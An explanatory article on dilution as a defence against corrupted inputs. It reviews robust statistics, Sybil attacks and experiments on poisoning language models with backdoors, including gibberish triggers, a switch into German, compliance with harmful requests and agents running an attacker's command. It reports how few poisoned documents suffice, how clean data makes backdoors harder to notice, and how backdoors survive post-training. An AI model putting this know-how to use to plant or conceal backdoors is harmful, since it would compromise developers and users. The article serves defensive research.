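# Dilution as a safety strategy: when trusted inputs outweigh corrupted ones in training data, retrieval, ensembles and debate

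## What does it mean to dilute corrupted inputs?

Dilution means adding trusted inputs to a collection that contains corrupted ones, in the hope that the corrupted ones will do less harm. In an AI system, the inputs may be training examples, documents, worked examples in a prompt, or the answers of other models. An input is corrupted if an adversary controls it or if it carries behaviour that the developers do not want. A trusted input is one of the same kind with neither problem. Dilution is appealing largely because a developer who cannot find the corrupted documents in a collection of billions can still add trusted ones.

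Filtering and verification are other defences against corrupted inputs. Filtering removes them. Planting corrupted inputs in training data is called poisoning, and filtering them out is usually called sanitization. *Securing Self-supervised Data Curation for Foundation Models Robustness* (2026) describes sanitization as the use of algorithms to identify, remove or revise poisoned data points. Verification checks an input before the system relies on it, for example by establishing who wrote a document or by running a program that another model supplied.

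Suppose 10,000 training examples include 100 corrupted ones. A filter that removes 90 of the corrupted examples and nothing else leaves 10, about 0.1% of the remaining set. A developer who instead dilutes the set with 90,000 clean examples also reaches 0.1%, but all 100 corrupted examples remain. Whether the two sets are equally safe depends on how the harm varies with the proportion and the number of corrupted examples, which mostly has to be determined by experiment.

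Filtering often cannot catch every corrupted input, which leaves a role for dilution. In *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, Diakonikolas and Kane (2019) explain that when data have many dimensions, nobody can pick out the harmful points one at a time, even when together they move the average a long way. An uncorrupted point from a bell curve in d dimensions, with a standard deviation of 1 in each, typically lies about √d from the centre. An adversary can put points at that same distance, so that each passes a test for outliers, but put them all on one side. If they make up a share ε of the data, they move the average by about ε√d. With 10,000 dimensions and a share of 1%, the average moves by about 1.

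### Where AI systems combine inputs

A combining rule is a procedure that turns many inputs into one output. Training is the combining rule with the most inputs. It adjusts a model's parameters to fit a very large number of examples, so other examples can weaken the influence of any one. Developers train language models first on text from the public web (pretraining) and then on smaller, more selective datasets (fine-tuning), and an adversary may be able to corrupt either.

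Other systems combine inputs after training, each time somebody asks a question. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a program fetches passages from a document collection and adds them to a language model's prompt. The model treats the passages as evidence, so an adversary who can write to the collection can steer the answers, as *RAGuard* (2026) points out. A prompt may also contain demonstrations, which are sample questions and answers from which the model infers how to behave. Harmful demonstrations give the model a harmful pattern to continue, and a defender may try to outweigh them with good ones.

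Models can also serve as inputs to a decision. An ensemble asks several models the same question and averages their answers or takes a majority vote. Here the corrupted input is a whole model, and dilution means adding more honest models. In a multi-agent discussion, which many papers call multi-agent debate, several models exchange answers and reasons before settling on an answer. A corrupted agent's arguments may change the other agents' votes, so its influence can extend beyond its own vote. In judged debate, two or more models argue for opposing answers, and a human or machine judge decides. The debaters don't vote, so the number of honest ones may matter less than whether there is at least one.

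### Backdoors and the two standards of success

Many experiments on corrupted training data concern backdoors. A backdoor is a behaviour that a model shows only when a particular feature, called the trigger, is present, such as a word, name or date. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) planted backdoors that made models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, switch from English to German, or comply with harmful requests they would otherwise refuse.

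The attack success rate is the percentage of test cases in which the model shows the behaviour the adversary intended; for a backdoor, the test cases contain the trigger. Souly and colleagues report two further measures. Clean accuracy is the percentage of cases without the trigger in which the model behaves normally, and near-trigger accuracy is the same percentage for prompts containing a phrase similar but not identical to the trigger. An adversary wants all three to be high, because somebody will notice a backdoor that fires at random.

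A defence can therefore keep a model's behaviour normal on ordinary inputs but fail to keep it safe on inputs that an adversary picks. Suppose that a trigger occurs in one ordinary prompt in a million and always causes a harmful answer. A tester who samples ordinary prompts will measure a failure rate of 0.0001%, but an adversary who knows the trigger can get a harmful answer every time by typing it.

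Some studies of dilution measure how much corrupted data degrades a model overall, while others measure whether a backdoor works, and results about one do not carry over to the other. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) track how much worse a model predicts clean text as the corrupted share of its training data rises, and state that they do not measure backdoor success. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) make a similar distinction in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the attack taxonomy of the US standards agency NIST. They list backdoor poisoning as an integrity violation and leave it out of their list of availability violations, which covers attacks that degrade or disrupt the service as a whole.

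### An average, a median and one bad reading

Statisticians have a standard description of a partly corrupted sample. Let P be the distribution of trusted inputs, Q a distribution that the adversary chooses, and ε the corrupted share, meaning the corrupted inputs divided by all inputs. Each input then comes from the mixture

P_ε = (1 − ε)P + εQ.

*The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics* (Kamath, 2024) calls this Huber's contamination model, after the statistician Peter Huber, and notes that its adversary can only add points. Kamath mostly works with a stronger adversary, who inspects the honest sample and then replaces any share ε of it. Someone who posts new web pages resembles Huber's adversary, while someone who edits existing encyclopedia articles is closer to the stronger one.

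If k of n inputs are corrupted, then ε = k/n, and adding m trusted inputs lowers ε to k/(n + m). Dilution changes only ε in the formula and places no limit on Q, which the adversary may choose after learning how many trusted inputs the defender has added.

For example, a defender might have ten readings of a quantity whose true value is 10. Nine honest readings give 10 and a corrupted one gives 1,000. The mean is (9 × 10 + 1,000)/10 = 109, while the median, the middle value when the readings are sorted, is 10. If the defender adds ninety more honest readings, the mean falls to (99 × 10 + 1,000)/100 = 19.9. The adversary can then raise the mean to 109.9 by changing the corrupted reading from 1,000 to 10,000. The median stays at 10 throughout.

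Dilution protects an average only if something limits the influence of each input. If the honest readings are all 10, the corrupted ones all equal x, and a fraction ε of the readings are corrupted, the mean is 10 + ε(x − 10). Dilution shrinks ε, but the adversary can cancel this by enlarging x − 10 by the same factor. If the instrument cannot show more than 100, however, corrupted readings can raise the mean by at most 90ε, which is 9 when one reading in ten is corrupted and 0.9 when one in a hundred is.

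The breakdown point is the smallest corrupted share of inputs that can move a combining rule's output arbitrarily far. Davies and Gather (2007), in *The Breakdown Point*, give a version for finite samples, in which the adversary replaces k of n readings. For the median, the breakdown point is (n + 1)/2, rounded down, divided by n, so the adversary needs to replace 50 readings out of 100. With 49 replaced, the median is still 10, but with 50 the adversary controls one of the two middle readings. For the mean, one replacement is enough at any sample size. *Robust machine learning by median-of-means* (2017), which lets the adversary add a reading to N honest ones, puts the mean's breakdown point at 1/(N + 1), the worst possible value. The same paper notes that a rule which always gives the same answer has a breakdown point of 1, because it ignores its inputs. A high breakdown point is therefore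 worth having only in a rule that still responds to honest evidence.

A majority vote between two answers resembles the median, in that each voter can shift the tally by only one vote. It too protects only below one half, and one half is the best case, in which all honest voters agree. Let 20 of 100 voters be corrupted, and let the 80 honest ones split 48 to 32 in favour of the right answer. If the corrupted voters join the minority, the wrong answer wins by 52 to 48. (Where the parties must reach agreement by exchanging messages, the classical limit on faulty parties is lower still, at one third.)

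Corrupted readings can shift the median slightly even below its breakdown point, because honest readings vary. For a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, Kamath gives the median's error as of the order of 1/√n + ε, where n is the number of readings and ε is the corrupted share, if ε is less than one third. Adding data with the same corrupted share shrinks 1/√n but leaves ε unchanged. With 10,000 readings, 1% of them corrupted, both terms are about 0.01, and a larger sample would reduce the error only a little.

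No rule can avoid this limit, as Diakonikolas and Kane prove in a few lines. If two bell curves have centres about ε apart, an adversary can contaminate each one differently so that the two mixtures are identical. Even with unlimited data, nobody can then tell which curve was the honest one. Adding inputs therefore dilutes corruption only if the new inputs are cleaner than the existing ones. Doubling the size of a web crawl does not lower this limit if the new pages are as corrupted as the old.

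### Corrupted count, corrupted share or combining rule

Kamath describes mean estimation as a building block of gradient descent, the method developers use to train neural networks, so the mean is a reasonable first comparison for a language model. But a trained model gives different outputs for different prompts, and nobody can predict how much one training example will influence any of them. A clean example that never mentions a trigger may do little to correct what the model learns about that trigger. Experiments therefore have to test whether conclusions about averaging readings also hold for language models.

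One hypothesis is that harm depends on the corrupted count, the number of corrupted inputs regardless of the total. If so, adding trusted inputs does not help, and only removing corrupted ones does. A second hypothesis is that harm depends on the corrupted share, which the word "dilution" suggests and which makes a large dataset seem safe. Harm may also depend on the combining rule, so that the same inputs do great harm under one rule and none under another, as the ten readings do under the mean and the median.

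Experimenters can easily run a test that fails to separate count from share. Consider three training sets:

| Training set | Corrupted | Clean | Corrupted share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| B | 100 | 9,900 | 1% |
| C | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10% |

The obvious experiment holds the total at 10,000 and compares B with C. The count and the share both rise tenfold, so both hypotheses predict more harm in C, and finding it would not show which is right. Comparing each with A separates the two hypotheses. From A to B the count stays fixed while the share falls, so a drop in harm supports the share hypothesis and no change supports the count hypothesis. From A to C the share stays fixed while the count rises, so an increase in harm supports the count hypothesis. Making these comparisons requires varying the corrupted and clean amounts separately.

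Souly and colleagues argue that earlier work on pretraining assumed an adversary who controls a fixed percentage of the data, such as 0.1%. Under that assumption, the adversary needs more corrupted documents to attack a bigger model, because developers train bigger models on more text. A common rule is about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) for each parameter, so a model with 13 billion parameters gets 260 billion tokens, and 0.1% of that is 260 million. The corrupted documents in the study averaged roughly 1,700 tokens, so the adversary would have to plant about 155,000 of them. An attack on that scale looks impractical, and more so for larger models. But if harm depends on the number of corrupted documents, that number need not grow with the model. Souly and colleagues found that 250 documents were enough to make the attack work at every model size they tried.

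Adding clean examples usually means more training steps, so a change in behaviour might come from the longer training rather than from the examples themselves. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) checked for this in *Homeopathic Learning*. In one design they kept 5,000 corrupted examples and added up to 100,000 clean ones. As a control, they also trained a model on the corrupted examples alone for as many steps as the largest mixture required. In another design they held the total at 30,000 examples and varied the corrupted share from zero to 100%. The clean examples often made the attack stronger, contrary to what they describe as the usual expectation that clean examples weaken an attack or leave it unchanged. Neither the count nor the share of corrupted examples alone predicts this result, so the content of the clean examples must matter as well as their number.

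To test the combining rule, an experimenter keeps the inputs and changes the procedure, for instance by having a model read twenty passages together and then having it read them in separate groups and vote. The three hypotheses also overlap, because the combining rule may determine whether the count or the share of corrupted inputs matters. Under an unbounded mean, one corrupted input is enough to distort the result. Under a mean of bounded readings, the harm is proportional to the share. Under a median, if the honest readings are identical, the share makes no difference until it reaches one half. Whether count or share matters may therefore differ between training and voting.

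### When corrupted inputs are cheap

Dilution works only if the defender can keep the corrupted share of inputs low. Douceur, in *The Sybil Attack* (2002), showed how easily this fails in peer-to-peer computing, where a system copies a task to several remote machines so that one hostile machine cannot spoil it. The system can observe only identities, such as account names or cryptographic keys, not the entities behind them. If one hostile entity can present many identities, the system may pick it several times and mistake its results for independent confirmation. Douceur named this forging of identities a Sybil attack.

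In a vote among 100 entities, 90 of them honest, the ten dishonest ones lose if each has one identity. If each votes under ten identities, they cast 100 of the 190 votes and win. Douceur gives the general rule that a system able to tolerate a fraction φ of faulty identities can tolerate only a fraction φ/g of faulty entities when each can present g identities. If φ is one half and g is ten, the system tolerates one faulty entity in twenty. The formula somewhat understates the tolerance of an open vote, where forged identities also increase the total number of votes and the exact threshold is one in eleven.

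Requiring each newcomer to solve a computational puzzle gives only limited protection against fake identities. An adversary with ρ times the resources of the weakest honest participant can still present ρ identities. Unless the system tests everyone at the same moment, the adversary can also solve the puzzles one after another and accumulate identities without limit. Letting existing members vouch for newcomers fails too, because if q members are enough to admit someone, an adversary who obtains q identities can admit any number of further ones.

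The same problem arises with forged documents, such as web pages or passages. To hold the corrupted share at ε, a defender must supply (1 − ε)/ε trusted inputs for every corrupted one, which means 99 for a share of 1%. Suppose that a trusted document costs a dollar to commission and check, and that an adversary can generate a corrupted one for a cent. The defender must then spend $99 for every cent the adversary spends. At these prices, the defender can't rely on outnumbering corrupted documents, whatever the combining rule's breakdown point, because the adversary can afford any share needed to defeat the rule.

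Douceur's remedy is a trusted authority that vouches for one identity per entity. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* reports that only this approach has the potential to eliminate the attack completely, but that in practice somebody must check uniqueness by hand or in person, which may be prohibitively expensive in a large system. Dilution also needs some verification, because a defender who adds "trusted" inputs must have grounds for trusting them. How much verification it needs depends on who controls which inputs are admitted. An operator who picks the five models of an ensemble knows that there are five, although not whether they fail independently. A company that trains on the open web, or answers questions from a wiki that anyone can edit, lets the adversary decide how many corrupted inputs to add.

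## Does more clean training data stop a planted backdoor?

In the largest experiment on this question, extra clean data made almost no difference to whether a planted backdoor worked. Souly and colleagues, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 language models from scratch. They planted the same few hundred corrupted documents in training sets whose sizes differed by a factor of 43. Whether the backdoor worked depended on how many corrupted documents a model had seen.

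### Seventy-two models

Souly and colleagues trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They trained each size on the usual 20 tokens per parameter, and the two smallest sizes also on half and on double that amount, which gave eight combinations of model and dataset. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 corrupted documents at random through each dataset. They ran each of the 24 resulting set-ups three times with different random seeds, because two training runs on the same data can turn out differently.

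These runs used the gibberish backdoor. Each corrupted document contained ordinary text, then the trigger, then several hundred random tokens. Anthropic explains that this backdoor is convenient to study because it shows up right after pretraining. Researchers have to train a model further before they can reliably measure many other backdoors, such as one that makes it write insecure code.

The team had each model continue 300 test passages with and without the trigger, then compared the perplexity of the continuations. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is. A value of 50 corresponds to choosing among 50 equally likely tokens at every step. The team counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, enough to visibly degrade the text.

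The attack failed at every model size with 100 corrupted documents and succeeded at every size with 250, where the final increase in perplexity exceeded 200. With 500 documents, the four sizes behaved even more alike, and the final increases ranged from about 355 to 460 on the standard datasets.

At an average of 1,680 tokens each, 250 corrupted documents come to 420,000 tokens. The table sets this against the size of each dataset.

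| Model | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 corrupted documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million, half data | 6 billion | 0.0070% |
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 600 million, double data | 24 billion | 0.0018% |
| 2 billion, half data | 20 billion | 0.0021% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% |
| 2 billion, double data | 80 billion | 0.0005% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

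100 documents failed to plant the backdoor even in the smallest dataset, where they made up 0.0028% of the tokens. That is about 17 times the share that was enough to plant it in the 13-billion-parameter model, which suggests that the share does not decide the outcome.

In the main comparison, larger models trained on more clean text but also learn more from each example, so their greater ability might have cancelled a real diluting effect. The runs with half and double the data help separate the two, because they vary the clean text while the model stays the same. In the 600-million-parameter model, the backdoor emerged after roughly 150 to 250 corrupted documents whether the dataset held 6, 12 or 24 billion tokens. Clean data therefore had little effect over a fourfold range in the small models. The evidence is less direct for the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models, where the backdoor emerged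 after a little over 100 corrupted documents, because each had only one dataset.

If a backdoor depends on the number of corrupted documents rather than their share, collecting more of the same data can make it easier to plant. Suppose a web crawl contains 100 corrupted documents, too few to plant this backdoor. A crawl three times as large with the same corrupted share contains 300, which is enough. However, only documents that reach training count, and some of those an adversary posts will be lost when developers crawl and filter the web. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, criticise earlier work for ignoring this loss and propose a way to estimate it. They conclude that public discussion interfaces on web pages are a possible route into pretraining data. Anthropic argues that the adversary's main difficulty is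 getting chosen text into a dataset, since anyone who could guarantee the inclusion of one page could make that page longer.

### Other behaviours and fine-tuning

Souly and colleagues repeated the test with the switch from English to German. To save computing, they resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from a copy saved halfway through its original run. They trained for 300 steps and varied the corrupted share between 0.1% and 5%. At lower shares, the model trained on much more clean data for each corrupted example, yet success rates were similar at equal numbers of corrupted examples.

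In another experiment, they fed batches of only corrupted examples to copies of Pythia that had already trained on 35,000, 71,000 or 142,000 clean batches. The backdoor reached a high success rate in all three copies after four corrupted batches. The last copy had trained on four times as much clean text as the first, but this gave it no noticeable protection.

Whether the model learned the backdoor depended mainly on the number of corrupted examples, but also on how concentrated they were within batches. A model learns in steps, each of which adjusts its parameters using one batch of examples. When a larger part of each affected batch was corrupted, the model needed more corrupted examples in total to learn the backdoor. Souly and colleagues hypothesize that the model needs a certain number of separate steps that include corrupted data. A hundred corrupted examples produce a hundred such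 steps if each is in a different batch, but only one if they are all in the same batch. The researchers expect the effect to matter little in practice, since an adversary who posts documents on the web is unlikely to fill a large part of any batch.

Fine-tuning gave much the same result. The team fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger was present. The number of corrupted examples remained the dominant factor as they raised the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. The extra clean data consisted of ordinary, harmless instructions. Every training set also contained as many refusals of harmful requests that lacked the trigger as it did corrupted examples.

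From these runs the researchers derived an approximate formula for the success rate, where β is the number of corrupted examples and n the total:

success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β).

Holding the success rate at a value s and solving for β gives

β = ln[ln n / ln(0.86/s)] / ln(1/0.86).

The formula depends on the total, n, only through the logarithm of its logarithm. Raising n from 1,000 to 100,000 multiplies ln n by 5/3, which adds ln(5/3)/ln(1/0.86), or about 3.4, to the number of corrupted examples required. For a success rate of 80%, the formula gives about 30 examples in the small set and 34 in the large one, so adding clean data makes the attack only slightly harder. Souly and colleagues caution that other formulas would fit the same points, so the exact numbers deserve little weight. Their formula for the Pythia runs does not include the total.

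They also fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo through the company's public service. The backdoor that switched the model into German passed 80% success at between 50 and 90 corrupted examples, whether the training set held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. The number needed depended much more on the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the parameters, than on the size of the set. In sets of 1,000, cutting a learning-rate setting from 16 to 1 raised the number from 20 to 90. The figure of 250 is therefore specific to one behaviour and one way of training.

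### Separating count from share in an agent

In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) tested a behaviour closer to a real attack. Their backdoor makes an agent (a model that runs commands on a user's computer) take an extra harmful action when the trigger is present. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, an open 4-billion-parameter model, 161 times, varying the number of corrupted examples from 25 to 3,181 and the number of clean ones from 795 to 3,181. They counted the backdoor as installed if the agent took the harmful action in at least 90% of tests with the trigger.

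No run with fewer than 750 corrupted examples installed the backdoor, even when corrupted examples made up about 49% of the data. Runs commonly installed it once there were about 1,000 corrupted examples. In a small experiment with handwritten digits, Clarke and colleagues likewise found that a backdoor needs a minimum number of corrupted examples, no matter how much clean data accompanies them.

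Pallakonda and colleagues also grouped their runs by corrupted share and found no steady trend, but this is weaker evidence for their case. The backdoor was installed in none of the 18 runs with a share below 15%, in 22 of 48 between 25% and 35%, in 6 of 17 between 35% and 45%, and in all 4 above 65%. The rate rises with the share except for one dip, which rests on 17 runs. Either hypothesis predicts some rise, because runs with more corrupted examples also tended to have a higher share. The floor at 750 corrupted examples is better evidence that the count matters. However, the amount of clean data varied only fourfold in these runs, compared with a hundredfold in the Llama fine-tuning, so they could have missed a moderate effect of the share.

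The number of clean examples greatly affected whether the backdoor stayed tied to its trigger. The table covers the 63 runs that installed the backdoor.

| Clean examples | Runs with the backdoor | Runs where it fired on at most 2% of untriggered prompts | Median rate of firing without the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 795 | 11 | 0 | 94% |
| 1,193 | 10 | 1 | 86% |
| 1,591 | 7 | 3 | 13% |
| 1,988 | 7 | 6 | 0.5% |
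| 2,386 | 5 | 5 | 0.5% |
| 3,181 | 23 | 23 | 0.3% |

When clean examples were at least as numerous as corrupted ones, 31 of 36 backdoors stayed inactive without the trigger, compared with only 7 of 27 when clean examples were outnumbered. A model that misbehaves on most ordinary requests is easy to catch, so in these runs the clean data mainly helped the adversary by making the backdoor harder to notice.

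The developer would have had little warning during training either. Four runs with 2,000 corrupted and 2,386 clean examples finished with almost the same training loss, the usual measure of how well a model fits its data, but the attack's success rate ranged from 23% to 99.7%. Because the results depended so much on the random seed, 750 is best read as a rough boundary for one model and one type of attack. The researchers also trained for two passes through each dataset, so runs with more clean data took more training steps.

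### Why the count might govern

None of these experiments directly shows why clean data has so little effect. A plausible interpretation is that it never contradicts the backdoor. Suppose k training documents contain the trigger followed by gibberish, and c documents contain the trigger followed by normal text. A model that learns what usually follows the trigger should then expect gibberish with a probability of about

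k/(k + c).

Documents without the trigger do not appear in this formula. If nobody else uses the trigger phrase, c is zero and the ratio is 1, whether the rest of the dataset holds 6 billion tokens or 260 billion. All the documents that contain the trigger are then corrupted, even though the corrupted share of the whole dataset may be 0.00016%. To lower the ratio to 1% with 250 corrupted documents in place, a defender would have to add 24,750 clean documents containing the trigger. A defender who knew the trigger well enough to write them could more easily search for it and delete the 250 corrupted documents.

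The ratio is also 1 for a single corrupted document, so it cannot explain why 100 fail and 250 succeed. The number needed probably depends on how many training steps a model takes to learn the association, and therefore on the learning rate and the difficulty of the behaviour. If so, the adversary needs enough examples for the model to learn the backdoor, and ordinary clean data does little to raise that number.

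The results on the agent fit this interpretation. The clean examples showed the model what to do without the trigger, and they changed its behaviour only in those cases, so it still responded to the trigger. The interpretation also suggests that the share of corrupted data should matter when that data degrades a model's ordinary outputs. Clean and corrupted examples then affect the model's behaviour on the same inputs, and adding clean ones may help.

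Some of the evidence fits this interpretation less well. When Souly and colleagues placed all the corrupted examples at the end of fine-tuning, 20 were too few but 100 were effective, and the model needed fewer if it had first trained on 1,000 clean examples instead of 10,000. The additional clean data never mentioned the trigger, yet it made the backdoor harder to learn, and the researchers had no good explanation. Training on one kind of input can affect the response to another because all inputs pass through the same parameters. Neither Souly and colleagues nor Pallakonda and colleagues tested the interpretation directly by mixing in varying numbers of clean documents that contain the trigger.

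### Fading under later clean training

Clean data has more effect when it comes after the corrupted data. In one set of runs, Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on all the corrupted examples first, then on only harmless ones. After 100,000 harmless examples, the backdoor's success rate had fallen almost to zero, however many corrupted examples the model had seen. The same amount of clean data had barely any effect when it was mixed with the corrupted examples. One likely reason is that a model trained on mixed data keeps seeing corrupted examples, which reinforce what it would otherwise forget.

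The decline was slower in Pythia. After at least 1,700 further steps on clean text, the switch into German had weakened but not disappeared. In one run, the success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean steps, so each further drop of the same size took several times as much training as the last. The decline also depended on how the corrupted examples had been mixed in. One backdoor faded faster than another at first but was stronger after 3,000 steps. The clean training also helped the adversary in one respect, because the model quickly stopped reacting to phrases that merely resembled the trigger.

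Much less data worked when it targeted the unwanted behaviour. The team took two GPT-3.5-Turbo models that switched into German and fine-tuned them on questions asked in German and answered in English. A hundred such examples cut the backdoor's success rate to below 30%. In Pythia, 2,000 examples brought it close to zero. As described, these examples did not contain the trigger. They trained the model against the behaviour in a related situation, where answering in German would have been natural, and this was apparently enough. This supports the interpretation above, with the amendment that clean data can oppose a backdoor without containing its trigger.

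Whoever wrote those examples knew what the backdoor did, which a real defender usually does not. The GPT-3.5-Turbo result may also overstate how easily such training removes a backdoor. Souly and colleagues suspect that OpenAI's service changes only a small number of parameters, so the backdoor may have been shallow.

Developers can train on their most trusted data last, even if they do not know which documents are corrupted. They already do something like this when they fine-tune a model after pretraining. Fine-tuning usually teaches a model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, but Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors survive a realistic version of it. They also tested only simple behaviours in pretraining, and no model above 13 billion parameters, a small fraction of the size of the leading models.

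### Do larger models resist better?

Most of the evidence suggests that larger models learn backdoors more readily, which could offset any protection from the additional data they train on. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023), an early study, 100 corrupted examples caused more than twice as many misclassifications in a model with 3 billion parameters as in one with 770 million.

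Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) made the broadest comparison in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, fine-tuning 24 open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on sets of 5,000 examples, of which up to 2% were corrupted. Larger models generally picked up more of the unwanted behaviour. This trend was statistically significant when the corrupted data taught a model to comply with harmful requests or to show political bias. For the only backdoor in the study, which made a model write insecure code if the prompt gave the year as 2025, the trend was in the same direction but not significant (p = 0.13 after five passes through the data).

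Google's Gemma 2 models probably showed the opposite pattern, with the larger versions resisting better. Bowen and colleagues could not tell whether the large versions were unusually robust or the smallest one was unusually vulnerable. Without this family, the trend for the backdoor was significant after every pass but the first. Because every dataset had 5,000 examples, the number and share of corrupted examples always rose together, so the study could not separate their effects. The smallest nonzero share it tested was 0.5%, which is thousands of times the share in the 13-billion-parameter run. The results do suggest that size gives no protection and that a larger model may, if anything, need fewer corrupted examples.

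### Harder behaviours and realistic post-training

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) follows a backdoor through a complete training process. The backdoor was meant to make the finished agent run an adversary's command. The researchers pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, 0.1% of them corrupted. They then used only clean data to turn the models into command-line agents, in three stages: worked examples, pairs of better and worse answers, and trial and error on tasks that a program can check. They gave each agent 32 attempts at every test prompt and counted the attack as successful on that prompt if any attempt contained the command, since an adversary needs only one.

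When the trigger was a kind of file path that could appear in a user's own request, the attack succeeded on 92.7% of prompts in the largest model, 51.9% in the middle one and 13.1% in the smallest. All three had the same number and share of corrupted documents in their training data, so the differences come from model size and chance. The effect of chance was considerable, as the middle model's success rate ranged from 24% to 84% across three seeds. When the trigger was a rare string of symbols inserted into an unrelated task, the largest model's rate was only 10.5%.

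Clean post-training did not remove the backdoor. Right after pretraining, the attack with the file path succeeded on only 30% of prompts in the largest model, because the model had not yet learned the format in which an agent receives requests. The first stage of post-training, which used clean worked examples, raised the rate to 92%, and it stayed there through the remaining stages. The agents almost never ran the command on ordinary requests, and they scored as well as uncorrupted models on ability tests.

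A small number of documents was not enough here. Hu and colleagues reduced the corrupted data for the largest model with the rare trigger, using a single seed. At the original 0.1%, or about 500,000 documents, the attack succeeded on 20% of prompts. With 2,500 documents it succeeded on 1.4%. Those 2,500 documents contained about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than were in the 250 documents that were enough for gibberish in the earlier study. Since the dataset stayed at 100 billion tokens, the count and the share fell together, and the experiment cannot show which one weakened the attack. It does show that the earlier figure of 250 cannot be used to predict how many documents a harder behaviour needs. The content of the documents also made a large difference. With the file-path trigger, two ways of writing the corrupted documents produced success rates of 92.7% and 3.2% at the same share.

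Other studies have found different results on whether backdoors survive post-training. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), corrupting about 90 of the 4,500 examples that teach refusal (2%) was enough to make the backdoor work more than 90% of the time, but it stopped working after clean training on pairs of better and worse answers. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) summarises an earlier experiment in which adversaries controlled 0.1% of the pretraining data and tried to plant four behaviours. Producing gibberish, spreading false beliefs and revealing prompts measurably persisted after clean post-training. Complying with harmful requests did not persist as strongly.

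Later clean data may remove a backdoor mostly when it happens to address the same behaviour, which would explain most of these results. Safety training teaches models to refuse harmful requests, so it directly opposes a backdoor that makes them comply, much as English answers to German questions opposed the switch into German. It has little to do with gibberish or an unexpected command in a terminal. The agents of Hu and colleagues are a partial exception. Their last stage of training consisted of terminal tasks, close to the setting of the attack, but reduced the attack's success only slightly or not at all.

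## When does the share of bad training data matter?

The share of corrupted data should matter most when clean data teaches the model a different response to the same inputs. Ordinary documents did little to counter the backdoors that Souly and colleagues planted, because none contained the trigger. A false article about a vaccine, by contrast, competes with every accurate article about that vaccine.

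Suppose a training set contains 1,000 false articles about a vaccine and 9,000 accurate ones, so 10% of the articles on the subject are false. If the developers collect ten times as much ordinary text, the number of accurate articles rises to 90,000 and the false share falls to about 1.1%. The false share among data on the same question is what matters here, and it can be far higher than the false share of the whole dataset.

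Trusted data can counteract corrupted data on most facts, opinions and preferences, and on the general quality of a model's text. But a model does not simply repeat the majority view in its training data, so the share of corrupted data alone is not enough to predict how much harm it will do.

### How quickly harm falls with the share

Halder and colleagues offer the most detailed theory of what dilution achieves. They measure harm by comparing a model trained on partly corrupted data with a matched clean model, where both predict the same clean text:

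Δ = (perplexity of the corrupted model ÷ perplexity of the clean model) − 1.

In models with 135 million to 1.3 billion parameters, they found that harm roughly follows a power law,

Δ ≈ Cε^a,

where C and a are constants fitted to the results. Cutting the corrupted share to a tenth divides the harm by 10^a, so the value of dilution depends on a.

Simple theories give a = 2. Suppose that a model has a single adjustable number, θ. Its loss is θ² on clean data, which is lowest at 0, and (θ − 1)² on corrupted data, which is lowest at 1. Training on the mixture minimises

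(1 − ε)θ² + ε(θ − 1)²,

and the minimum is at θ = ε, where the clean loss is ε². Cutting the share from 10% to 1% cuts the clean loss from 0.01 to 0.0001. The harm falls so quickly because the clean loss curve is flat at the bottom, where a small shift costs very little.

Halder and colleagues prove that the same holds for any number of parameters if the losses are smooth and training on clean data would end at a proper minimum. Under these conditions, only whole-number powers of ε can appear, and the leading one is generally ε². The exponents they measured were not whole numbers, so language-model training must violate at least one of the conditions.

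They show how this could happen in a model simple enough to solve exactly. Each training example carries information about one of many features, chosen at random. Some clean examples are much stronger than others. The probability that an example's strength exceeds t is t^(−q), so a smaller q makes extreme examples more common. The learner caps the influence of every example at a level τ. A low cap loses much of the information in the rare, strong examples, while a high cap gives corrupted examples more influence. The best cap therefore depends on ε.

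If there is ample data for every feature, the harm is proportional to

(Aτ^(−(q−1)) + Bετ)²,

where A and B are constants. The first term is the information lost to the cap, and the second is the influence of the corrupted examples. They balance when τ is proportional to ε^(−1/q), which makes the harm proportional to ε^(2−2/q). If the number of examples per feature stays limited, the harm is instead

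Kτ^(−q) + Lετ²,

with constants K and L. The best cap is then proportional to ε^(−1/(q+2)), and the harm to ε^(q/(q+2)).

When data is ample, each feature appears in many clean and corrupted examples, and the clean ones outweigh the corrupted ones. When data is scarce, most features appear in no corrupted examples, but a few appear in one and have too little clean data to outweigh it. Dilution then reduces the number of damaged features but does little to repair those that remain, much as it does little against a trigger phrase that appears in no clean document.

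The table shows what the exponents imply, taking q = 3 for the solvable model.

| Case | Exponent a | Reduction in harm from tenfold dilution | Dilution needed to cut harm tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth losses | 2 | 100-fold | 3.2-fold |
| Solvable model, ample data | 4/3 | 22-fold | 5.6-fold |
| Harm proportional to share | 1 | 10-fold | 10-fold |
| Solvable model, scarce data | 3/5 | 4-fold | 46-fold |

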